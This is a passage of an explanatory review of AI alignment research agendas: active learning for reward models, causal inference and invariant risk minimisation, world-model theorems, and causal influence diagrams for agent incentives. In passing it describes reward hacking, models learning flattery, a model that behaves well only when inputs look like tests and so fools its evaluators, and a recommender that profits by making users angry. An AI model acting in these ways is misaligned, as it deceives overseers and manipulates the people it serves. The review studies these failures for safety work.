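| Evenly matched | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Disputed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Agreed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

The average is 0.5 for both the evenly matched pair and the disputed pair, but only the disputed pair is worth asking about. If the person prefers the first answer in that pair, the odds that Model 1 is the better model rise from 1:1 to 9:1. The same reply about the evenly matched pair would leave the odds unchanged.

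Researchers had known for decades that they should choose data to reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters, but calculating this directly takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 candidate questions and two possible replies to each, choosing the first question requires 2,000 updates of the posterior. Houlsby and colleagues avoided these updates by writing the same quantity in terms of predictions, as above, which requires only the existing posterior. They applied the rule to Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models whose posteriors are much easier to approximate than those of deep networks, and showed how to extend it to learning people's preferences.

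With deep networks, researchers usually approximate the posterior with an ensemble. Many also replace the entropies with the variance of the members' predictions, which is 0, 0.16 and 0 in the table.

### Games and simulated robots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known early test of active learning in this area, and the 2018 reward modelling plan built on that experiment. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. People compared one- to two-second clips of the agents' behaviour, and an ensemble of three reward models learned from their choices. The algorithm selected clips by drawing ten times as many pairs as it needed and keeping those on which the three models' predictions varied most.

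Christiano and colleagues also ran the tasks with randomly chosen pairs. Gleave and Irving write that choosing pairs by disagreement instead made learning more efficient in about three quarters of the tasks. The original paper is much less encouraging, calling the method a crude approximation and reporting that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance". It shows the results for each task only as learning curves, averaged over five runs for robotics and three for Atari, so a small advantage could easily be luck. The labels in this comparison also came from the tasks' true rewards, not from people.

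The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, agents sometimes learned bizarre behaviour. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and its volleys went on indefinitely. Asking for comparisons throughout training prevents this because people judge the agent's new behaviour, even without a clever method for selecting clips.

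Active learning could also save little money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari game cost about $25. They concluded that further reductions in labeling already brought diminishing returns.

The next project, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), dropped active learning. The researchers would have preferred to choose clips by uncertainty, but they found that using an ensemble to do so worked no better than choosing at random and slowed down updates to the reward model. They instead saved human effort by starting the agent off with recordings of expert play, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The 2018 plan, which recommended active learning, came out in the same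 month as this paper, and Jan Leike and Shane Legg co-wrote both.

### Explaining the mixed results

In a master's thesis at Oxford, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (2019), Clarke tried to find out what had gone wrong. Clarke listed seven possible causes and tested most of them on CartPole, a simple task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Labels again came from the true reward.

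| Possible cause | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reward model keeps training from its old state | Retrain it from scratch after each batch of labels | Helped random choice as well as BALD |
| Batches of questions are too large | Choose one pair at a time instead of ten | BALD needed fewer labels |
| The selection rule is wrong | Compare four rules | None beat random choice |
| The method of estimating uncertainty is wrong | Compare an ensemble with dropout | Neither beat random choice |
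| The uncertainty estimates are poor | Make half the candidates copies of one pair | BALD coped, while random choice did badly |
| The task is too easy | Try a harder task | BALD beat random choice |
| The agent rarely does anything informative | Try a task where few clips show success or failure | BALD still found useful clips, but Clarke left the question open for more complex tasks |

Large batches cause trouble because the ten most informative pairs may be nearly identical. Once a person has judged the first, judging the other nine adds little information. Christiano and colleagues had started with a batch of 500.

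The difficulty of the task mattered most. The reward model needed only about 30 labels to solve CartPole. Clarke argued that uncertainty estimates tend to be poor until a model has seen about 50, so the task was solved before the ensemble's estimates could help choose useful queries. Clarke then tried a four-by-four grid with a goal square and a lava square. Each clip showed a single move, and when the agent moved at random, about 95% of clips contained no reward or penalty. BALD needed clearly fewer labels than random selection on this task, although this result rests on only three runs.

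Active learning can also fail if informative behaviour is too rare. If 1% of clips show the agent reaching a goal, five pairs chosen at random have about a 10% chance of including such a clip. A pool of 50 pairs has a 63% chance, so a good selection rule will often have one to choose. If only 0.01% of clips show it, even the pool has only a 1% chance of including one. Asking people about imagined behaviour could help, but that requires a world model.

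Clarke concluded that active learning helps when a task needs a fair number of labels and the agent produces informative behaviour often enough for the selection rule to find it. This plausibly explains why results vary so much from task to task. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) describes a similar pattern with simulated robot arms, where choosing by disagreement helped on some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference on others.

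### Reward models with the same pretraining

Language models looked like a better opportunity, because they needed tens of thousands of comparisons and reading two summaries takes longer than watching two short clips. Gleave and Irving tested the idea on a language model with 417 million parameters, using about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The model could train on the answers to only 4,096 of them. To choose each one, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and used one of three rules to pick the most informative. One rule took the comparison with the least confident overall prediction, and another took the one with the highest variance across the ensemble. The third, Thompson sampling, picked a member of the ensemble at random and took the comparison that member scored highest.

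None of the selection rules did significantly better than random choice. The rules could have been poor, or the comparisons might all have been about equally useful, so Gleave and Irving tested the uncertainty estimates directly. To measure an ensemble's error on each comparison, they trained a separate model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and rose to at most 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, the best estimates explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

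They attribute this to how developers build reward models. Each member of the ensemble starts as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialized final layer, and trains on a different random half of the data. Fine-tuning changes the copies only slightly. If the pretrained model cannot reliably distinguish accurate figures in a summary from invented ones, for example, all the reward models are likely to inherit that weakness and give similar scores when their scores should differ to indicate uncertainty.

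Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but this also removes the disagreement between models that active learning depends on. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models with different pretraining made better ensembles, which supports the idea that shared pretraining is the problem. But pretraining several large models just to choose questions would cost far more than the labels it saved.

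The experiment covered only one fairly narrow task, and the algorithm could choose only among comparisons that other researchers had already collected, so it could not create more informative ones. The experiment is still important evidence because the labels came from people, who often disagree about summaries. The least confident predictions were often for pairs of summaries that people disagreed about.

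By then, pretraining on existing data had reduced the need for labels, as active learning had been expected to do. The 2018 chart lists existing data in a separate row. Gleave and Irving cite an experiment in which 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a language model to continue passages in a given style, and people preferred its continuations 88% of the time.

### Gains with simulated raters

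Results improved sharply two years later in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). Google's Gemini Nano model wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and an algorithm chose two to show to a simulated rater, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro. Ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano estimated the uncertainty. To keep them diverse, training penalised each network for moving away from its own random starting point.

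The best rule did not always ask the most informative question. The table shows why, with invented scores from two members of an ensemble.

| Answer | Member 1 | Member 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 |

The members disagree most about C and D. Under the usual formula for preferences, one gives C a 12% chance of beating D and the other gives it 88%. A rule that selects the pair with the greatest disagreement would therefore choose C and D, although both members rank them as the two worst answers. Double Thompson sampling picks a member at random and takes its top-ranked answer, then draws members again until one ranks a different answer first. It would select A and B, and that comparison would help to decide which answer to give.

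In the experiment, looking for the greatest disagreement worked very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling needed only about 3,000 queries to reach the quality that ordinary sampling reached with 30,000. The language model stayed fixed, and the reward model improved its output only by picking the best of 100 answers.

Much of the same team went further in March 2026. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained the language model as well, a version of Google's Gemma with 9 billion parameters. Their algorithm repeats the following steps:

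1. The language model writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts which answer the rater would prefer in every possible pair, and the algorithm selects the pair whose predictions vary most.
3. The rater chooses between the two answers.
4. The algorithm updates the reward model and the ensemble.
5. It updates the language model to make answers that the reward model favours more likely.

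For example, the task in one prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The ensemble members' predictions differed least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most for "positive" and "Neutral", so the algorithm would have sent the latter pair to the rater.

Each member of the ensemble adds together the outputs of two small networks, one that is trained and one that keeps its random starting values. With enough data, the trained network can compensate for the random one, but where data are lacking, the differences between the random networks make the members' predictions differ. This provides some of the diversity that Gleave and Irving had found missing, and it adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. However, all the members still rely on one pretrained model, so they can share its weaknesses.

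The other important change concerns the training signal. If the reward model thinks an answer has a probability p of beating its rival, the language model receives the signal

p − 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. Without the nudge, an answer with a 70% chance of winning gets 0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. If ε is 0.01, they get 0.21 and −0.19. The change looks trivial, but without it performance collapsed after a certain amount of training unless the researchers lowered the learning rate, which also held back progress.

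The full algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels to match conventional RLHF trained on 200,000. In the conventional version, every comparison used answers from the original language model, and training began only after all the labels had been collected.

The tenfold gain therefore combines two changes, updating continually and choosing pairs by uncertainty. When Asghari and colleagues tested continual updating with randomly chosen pairs, it did much better than conventional RLHF, and adding uncertainty improved the results further. They describe both contributions as enormous but do not quantify either. Active learning should get credit for only part of the gain, since Christiano and colleagues had already shown that asking questions throughout training helps, whether or not the questions are cleverly chosen.

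Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, with a million labels as effective as a billion under conventional RLHF. They extrapolated this figure by fitting a curve to the measured win rates and extending it for conventional RLHF to 5,000 times as many labels as they had used. Small errors in such a curve grow quickly. For example, if the fitted curve had the remaining gap to a perfect win rate shrinking in proportion to n^(−0.10), where n is the number of labels, but the true exponent were −0.12, conventional RLHF would need only about 1,200 times as many labels, rather than 5,000, to close the gap by the same amount. The projected gain would then fall by three quarters.

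The rater in this experiment was again a model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. Asghari and colleagues chose a rater much larger than the model being trained because human preferences are also likely to be more complex than the smaller model can represent. But unlike people, a simulated rater does not get tired or change its standards during the day. Active learning also tends to pick unusual comparisons, which people might find harder to judge than typical ones. The strongest results for active learning on language models come from simulated raters, while the test on human comparisons found no benefit. The methods also differed in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that human raters would erase the gain, but it is a good reason to test the new algorithm with people before relying on the tenfold figure.

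Other recent work is divided. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) questions the value of active selection for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It argues that a strong pretrained model already produces a rich set of candidate answers, which leaves less for a selection rule to add. Asghari and colleagues also could not make methods without a reward model competitive. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a bound on the number of labels that depends on the difficulty of the particular problem, whereas earlier guarantees mostly covered the worst case. Interest continues with *AERO* (November 2026), which again uses disagreement within an ensemble to reduce the feedback RLHF needs.

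### Do cheaper labels make AI safer?

Both Google experiments measured how often a simulated rater preferred the trained model's answers, which mainly reflects how useful the answers are. Dwaracherla and colleagues drew their prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and hoped that efficient exploration might bring superhuman creativity decades sooner. Asghari and colleagues call it a cornerstone on the path to "safe artificial superintelligence", but their prompts cover subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, and they did not measure whether the model deceived people less or caused less harm.

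Cheaper labelling could plausibly help with safety anyway. If developers need only a tenth as many judgements, they can afford to hire experts instead of hurried contractors and to keep checking a model as its behaviour changes. This would matter most for tasks whose results few people can judge, such as finding a subtle flaw in security software.

But active learning makes training more efficient whatever the raters reward. If they prefer flattery, the model will learn to flatter from fewer examples. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) presents an active learning system for collecting preference data. It acknowledges that stronger reward models may increase the risk of reward hacking and that someone could use the system to train models towards undesirable preferences. It recommends safety evaluations and monitoring alongside the method.

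A more specific problem is that active learning can miss errors shared by the whole ensemble. Suppose every member gives a padded answer a 90% chance of beating a concise one, but careful raters would prefer the concise answer. This is the "agreed" pair in the first table. Its expected gain is 0 bits, so the algorithm gives it no priority and the error can persist indefinitely. Random questions would sometimes expose it, so a cautious developer would reserve part of the labelling budget for them, even if active learning made better use of the rest.

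Better questions also cannot help if people cannot judge the answers. Asghari and colleagues expect this to become a problem as models' answers get more complex, and suggest that AI systems could help raters by explaining why one answer might be better. Active learning could then choose which explanations people should check, but its value would depend on whether those explanations were honest.

### Searching for dangerous failures

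Researchers can also look for informative tests of a finished model instead of training data. In January 2022, Farquhar replied to Hobbhahn's question about Bayesian methods by predicting that searching for dangerous failures would become a huge problem for very general AI systems. He noted that existing research on active learning mostly dealt with small datasets and simple inputs, and he was more interested in very large ones.

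Searching for dangerous behavior can take far fewer tests than sampling prompts at random. If a model does something dangerous on one prompt in a million, testers who choose prompts at random need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. If a search method can find a region where the rate is one in a thousand, about 3,000 tests in that region are enough.

Farquhar also identified the main obstacle, which is that nobody can score every possible input. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10^47 sequences of just ten items. BALD can rank a list of candidates, but someone first has to generate candidates worth ranking. The goal also differs, because a tester wants to find the worst behaviour, which is not necessarily where an ensemble is most uncertain. A model that behaves well whenever its input looks like a test could also mislead every member of the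 ensemble.

Farquhar was right that finding failures would matter. Developers now put a great deal of effort into it, often using one language model to write test prompts for another. But these searches usually build on prompts that have already caused failures and don't estimate epistemic uncertainty, so they resemble active learning more in their goal than in their method.

### Verdict

Human judgement has been a bottleneck, as predicted, but in a different form. In 2017 the worry was the number of labels needed. Pretraining has since made it possible to learn ordinary preferences from far fewer labels, and the harder problem now is finding enough people who can reliably judge difficult work.

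In 2022, it was fair to conclude that active learning had faded. Researchers had tried it on games, robots and language models, and choosing at random usually worked about as well. The experiments of 2024 and 2026 are strong enough to reopen the question, so the claim that active learning would help with alignment is now untested. There is no good evidence that leading developers choose their training comparisons this way, and nobody has measured whether doing so reduces a safety failure. A trial that could settle the question would use human raters on a large model, compare active with random questions under the same continual updating, and count harmful or deceptive answers as well as wins.

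## Causal inference as a route to models that generalise

Uncertainty estimates and active learning help people deal with situations a model cannot handle, by showing them when to step in or what to label. Causal inference was meant to make such situations rarer. Correlations often disappear in a new setting, but the causal relationships behind them usually persist, so a model that had learned the causes should stay reliable when conditions change. Plaut's CoinRun agent, for example, failed because it had learned to run to the wall, which only coincided with the reward in training, instead of to the coin, which caused it.

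The problem claim is that models relying on such correlations will fail when conditions change, and the method claim is that causal inference techniques will produce models that won't. The best-known advocates of these ideas wrote more about robustness and human-level AI than about catastrophic risk. But the ideas were clearly relevant to safety researchers, who worry a great deal about agents that behave well in tests and badly in use.

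### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed much of the mathematics of causal inference. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorted questions into three levels. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

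| Level | Activity | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? |
| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

The gap between the first two levels can be large. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases but only 20% of the mild ones.

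| Patients | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 40% | 20% |
| Mild | 90% | 80% |
| All, as observed | 50% | 68% |
| All, if doctors treated everyone or no one | 65% | 50% |

The drug helps both groups, yet patients who took it recovered less often, because most of them were severely ill to begin with. The observed rate is P(y | x), the probability of recovery given that a patient took the drug. The rate that a doctor needs is P(y | do(x)), the probability if someone intervenes and gives the drug. If severity, z, is the only thing that affects both treatment and recovery, then

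P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

This formula gives the last row of the table, but it depends on a causal assumption that the data cannot confirm. If the hospital had not recorded severity, records of a million more patients would not reveal that the drug works. Pearl wrote that nobody can infer the effects of interventions from passive observation alone, "regardless of how big the data".

He put deep learning on the first level, alongside textbook curve-fitting, because it optimises some property of the observed data. He wrote that no learning machine of the time could work out what would happen if a government banned cigarettes. He also argued that robustness to changed conditions requires a causal model, and that learning without one could not produce human-level AI.

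Bernhard Schölkopf, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, turned this criticism into a research programme. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), he pointed out that most successes of machine learning depended on test data that resembled the training data. For example, an online shop that relies only on correlations may recommend a laptop to someone who is buying a laptop bag. The two purchases are correlated, but people buy the bag because they already have the laptop.

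Schölkopf wanted machine learning to describe each variable by an equation:

X := f(direct causes of X, noise)

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged, so a model with the right equations needs only a small update when something changes. The hard part is finding the right equations. European countries with more storks have higher birth rates, which could be because storks bring babies, because babies attract storks, or because economic development affects both. Choosing among these explanations requires further assumptions or an experiment.

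### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) was the most influential attempt to bring this idea into deep learning. Its main example is a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pastures and most of those of camels show deserts, so the network can do well by classifying the landscape, but it then fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

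Developers usually shuffle all their data together, which hides the information needed to fix this. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed keeping data from different sources, which they call environments, separate. Suppose pasture appears in 80% of the cow photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between green and cows varies, but a cow's shape is good evidence in both countries. The method therefore looks for a representation of the image for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

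Solving that problem exactly is too difficult, so in practice the method minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the network's output and R_e is its average error in environment e. The second term penalises the network if scaling its output up or down a little would reduce the error in that environment. A network that relies on green will be too confident in one country and not confident enough in the other, so it is penalised. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

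The method gives up some accuracy for a rule that holds across environments, as a small example shows. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂, with random noise added at each step. In an environment where the variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10, the best prediction of Y is 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂. In one where it is 20, the best prediction is 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂. Predicting that Y equals X₁ is less accurate in both environments, but this rule doesn't change between them, and it still works if someone sets X₂ to a million.

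Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method by training a network to classify coloured handwritten digits as below five or not. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so no rule based on shape could be right more than 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
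| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network had learned to rely mostly on colour and did much worse than guessing on the test. The new method did almost as well as a network given no colour information. The result was impressive, but the researchers had built the task around the kind of correlation the method was designed to remove.

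### A comparison with equal tuning

Two of the method's four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, then tested it much more severely. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine training methods, including ordinary training, on seven collections of images. Each collection contained several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. They trained on all but one environment, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every environment.

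The researchers tried every method with 20 randomly chosen settings, such as different values of λ, for each hidden environment. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks. They compared three ways of choosing the best settings.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, all collections | Invariant risk minimisation, all collections | Ordinary training, coloured digits | Invariant risk minimisation, coloured digits |
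| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| A training environment left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

None of the eight alternatives beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets when combined with a larger network, altered copies of the images and careful tuning.

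Invariant risk minimisation had a large advantage on coloured digits only when the researchers could choose its settings by looking at the test environment, which may be why the original success did not carry over. When settings are chosen using held-out training images, the ones that look best are those that let the network use colour. The same problem arises when choosing a temperature for a Bayesian posterior.

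Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison was unusually fair, and it is strong evidence that earlier gains had come largely from weak baselines and uneven tuning. But they tested only image classifiers, and they did not claim that the alternatives could never work. They also questioned whether anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a mathematical reason for the poor results. They divided the features of an image into invariant ones, such as the cow's shape, and environmental ones, such as the background, whose link with the label varies. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so any failure would come from the method.

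When the image is a linear mixture of its features, the method works if there are more training environments than background features, so 1,000 background features require at least 1,001 environments. With fewer, the method can combine several background features so that their errors cancel. For example, grass might be better evidence of a cow in one country and fences in another, while some mixture of the two has the same best weight in both. The method then treats this mixture as invariant. A classifier that uses only the background can even have lower training error than the ideal one that ignores it.

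The results are worse for non-linear mixtures, which are more realistic. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that matches the ideal one on nearly all the training data but acts like an ordinary network on inputs far from that data. The share of training examples on which the constructed and ideal classifiers differ shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features. If the background correlations reverse strongly enough, the constructed classifier's accuracy falls almost to zero.

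The proof for non-linear mixtures shows that bad solutions exist and look nearly perfect, but it doesn't show that training always finds them. It also applies to several variants of the method, including one from David Krueger and colleagues that penalises differences in error between environments. The only reliable remedy was training environments that covered nearly everything the system might meet, and in that case ordinary training should also work.

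### What a robust agent must have learned

While the methods were struggling, the case for causal knowledge itself got stronger. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, however its developers trained it. The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent has to do well under every "local intervention" on every relevant variable, and under random mixtures of them. A local intervention fixes, shifts or flips a variable without reference to the others.
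- The agent's decision must not affect the environment. This fits a program that diagnoses patients, but not a robot that moves things around.
- The best decision has to depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could ignore it.
- The environment must not be one of a few finely tuned exceptions in which some variable never affects the best decision.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. Adapting to an unknown change is harder, so it requires at least the same knowledge.

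Richens and Everitt showed how an observer could recover the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. Suppose an agent bets on whether a seed will sprout. A gardener destroys the seed with probability p and otherwise waters it. A perfect agent switches its bet from yes to no when the chance of sprouting falls below 50%. If it switches when p passes 37.5%, the gardener is watering the seed with probability 62.5% at that point, so a watered seed sprouts with probability 0.5 / 0.625, or 80%. Similar bets reveal the chance for a seed that the gardener keeps dry. If the two chances differ, watering affects sprouting.

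For a perfect agent, such questions recover every causal link that matters to its score. For an imperfect agent, the recovered model may miss weak links, and its errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall when that shortfall is small. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026).

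The theorem strongly supports the view that causal knowledge matters, but it does not favour any particular way of getting it. An agent might acquire a causal model through invariant risk minimisation or through ordinary training on varied enough data, but the theorem does not guarantee that either will succeed. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data are not enough to determine what causes what, no training method can produce a fully robust agent. Data from an agent that acts and sees the results are not passive in Pearl's sense, because the agent is running experiments.

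A recent experiment in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) is consistent with this. It compared models with a built-in causal graph to models without one. When both had matched data and a full view of the environment, the graph did not reduce errors under new conditions. It helped when the view was partial or the layout changed, so building in causal structure may still be useful when information is missing.

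Causal models also leave a safety problem unsolved, because they help an agent pursue any goal more effectively, including a bad one. An agent that understood CoinRun perfectly could still aim for the wall instead of the coin.

### World models in general agents

A related theorem replaces new environments with new goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can carry out sequences of up to n sub-goals, with a success rate that falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. They proved that such an agent's policy contains a world model. If an action has probability P of leading to some result, an observer can recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

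√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the bound falls from about 75 percentage points for sequences of two sub-goals, which is too loose to be useful, to about 7 points for 101 sub-goals and 0.7 points for 10,001. An agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model.

The observer offers the agent choices between goals, such as getting more than k successes in 100 attempts at some action, or getting k or fewer. If the agent switches goals when k is near 70, the action probably succeeds about 70% of the time. Richens and colleagues tried a version of this in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, and recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

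The original proof assumes that the agent can see the whole environment and that the environment's rules never change, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the first assumption. The original proof shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to cope with new environments. Suppose a switch always starts a lamp and a fan at the same moment. The agent can plan well without knowing whether the lamp's circuit powers the fan, until someone disconnects the lamp. A capable agent may therefore model familiar conditions accurately and still fail when they change, which is the case safety researchers worry about.

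### Causal reasoning in language models

Pearl's argument seems to apply directly to language models, which first learn by predicting text that people wrote. Yet chatbots can now discuss what would happen if a government banned cigarettes. By 2023, as Richens and Everitt noted, language models had the best results on some tests of causal reasoning, and researchers disagreed about how the models achieved them.

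Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argued that language models only recite causal knowledge. In their view, a model can learn correlations between the causal statements in its training text, such as "smoking causes cancer", without having a causal model of smoking or cancer. The models they tested did not even recite such facts reliably.

This account also shows a gap in the argument from Pearl's three levels. The mathematics is correct, but text contains more than passive data about the world. Repair manuals, drug trial results and explanations of why bridges fell down describe other people's interventions and counterfactual reasoning, so a model trained only on text can still get information from the higher levels. Recall may be enough for familiar questions, but it is much less useful in a situation that nobody has described, where a safe system would have to work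 out the causes itself.

Several tests try to separate the two. CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, contains about 10,000 problems across Pearl's three levels. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), even frontier models made systematic errors on interventions and counterfactuals, but that is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Each CLadder problem also supplies the causal graph and the numbers, so it tests calculation, not whether a model can recognise when evidence is too weak to support a causal conclusion. People making real decisions often have to judge that first.

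In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) instead asked models 220 open-ended "what if" questions about science, society and mixtures of the two, and converted each answer into a graph of events and mechanisms. The graphs often had missing causal steps or disconnected parts, and some answers drifted away from the imagined change they were supposed to explore. They concluded that fluent answers often hide fragile causal reasoning. Models may have left out some steps that they knew, as people do when they explain things, but this is less likely to explain the drift.

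Two other tests, *CausalFlip* (2026) and *Caliper* (2026), aim to distinguish causal judgement from the use of familiar wording. Such tests are hard to build because questions about known causes may be in the training data, and new ones are difficult to generate automatically, as the case study *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) shows. Whether models understand causes or recall answers therefore remains disputed, and the answer may depend on the kind of question.

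### Verdict

The claim about the problem has held up, though in a different form. The standard examples in 2019 were photographs with misleading backgrounds. The same kind of error now matters more in the reward models used to train language models, such as those of Eisenstein and colleagues, which favoured lists. The theorems also give good reason to expect such failures in any agent that has not learned the relevant causes.

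The method claim has lost support. With equal tuning, invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary training, and there is no good evidence that leading developers use it. They rely instead on very large and varied training data. Arjovsky and colleagues anticipated this possibility in their 2019 paper, which ends with an imaginary conversation where a student remarks that ordinary training could find invariant rules given data from many environments. Such training has the same aim as the causal methods, but it does not separate the environments or penalise rules that vary between them, so its success is not evidence for those methods.

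## Causal tools for analysing agents and networks

Invariant risk minimisation worked poorly because it had to infer from data which patterns were causal. Causal inference is much easier when people already know which variables can affect which others. An agent's designers decide what it observes and what earns reward. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can look up how its parts connect and change any part. Researchers have used causal inference to predict what an agent will try to influence and to find which parts of a network produce its answers.

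### Drawing an agent's incentives

In June 2018, Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* used causal graphs to classify the ways an agent's goals can differ from its designers'. A year later, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) offered a general method in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. They wrote that it could identify algorithms with problematic incentives and help people design better ones.

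A causal influence diagram has three types of node, joined by arrows that run from causes to effects:

- A decision node is a choice the agent makes. Arrows into it show what the agent knows when it chooses.
- A utility node is something the agent tries to maximise.
- A chance node is anything else that matters, such as the weather or a user's mood.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply the diagrams to a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Two paths lead from its decision to its reward:

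posts → clicks

posts → user's later opinions → clicks

The designers want the system to use the first path, by showing posts that interest the user. The second path gives it an incentive to change the user. Suppose someone clicks on 20% of cookery posts and 10% of angry political posts, but would click on 40% of the angry ones after seeing a hundred of them. Showing 1,000 cookery posts would get 200 clicks. Showing 1,000 angry posts would get 370, with 10 from the first hundred and 360 from the rest, so the system gets more clicks by making the user angry.

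An agent can have this kind of incentive to control a variable X if and only if the diagram contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but they predate the posts, so no path leads from the decision to them and the agent has no incentive to control them. If the posts affected the user's typing speed but typing speed never affected clicks, the agent would also have no incentive to control typing speed, though it might still change as a side effect.

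The definition behind the test uses a counterfactual in which X responds to a different action, while everything else responds as if the agent had kept to its original action. If this would change the expected utility under every optimal policy, the agent has an incentive to control X. In Pearl's terminology, the change is the natural indirect effect of the decision through X.

Designers can remove the incentive by cutting the path. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of for real clicks. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward. In the example, 1,000 angry posts would earn 100 predicted clicks and 1,000 cookery posts would still earn 200. The fix works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts. A model that learned from users who had already become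 angry would bring the incentive back, so the researchers suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone.

They also give a test for whether the best decision depends on a given variable. Designers would want a decision to depend on a shutdown button but not on a university applicant's race. In their example, the inputs to a grade-prediction program don't include an applicant's race, but they do include the applicant's school, which race affects. Removing the school from the inputs cuts the causal path from race to the prediction.

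The diagrams show that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and their conclusions can be wrong if people draw the wrong arrows. They also assume that the agent does the best it can on the stated reward. A diagram of CoinRun would show an incentive to reach the coin, but Plaut's agent learned to run to the wall. A designer could therefore remove every bad incentive from the diagram and still train an agent with a bad goal.

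### From diagrams to MONA

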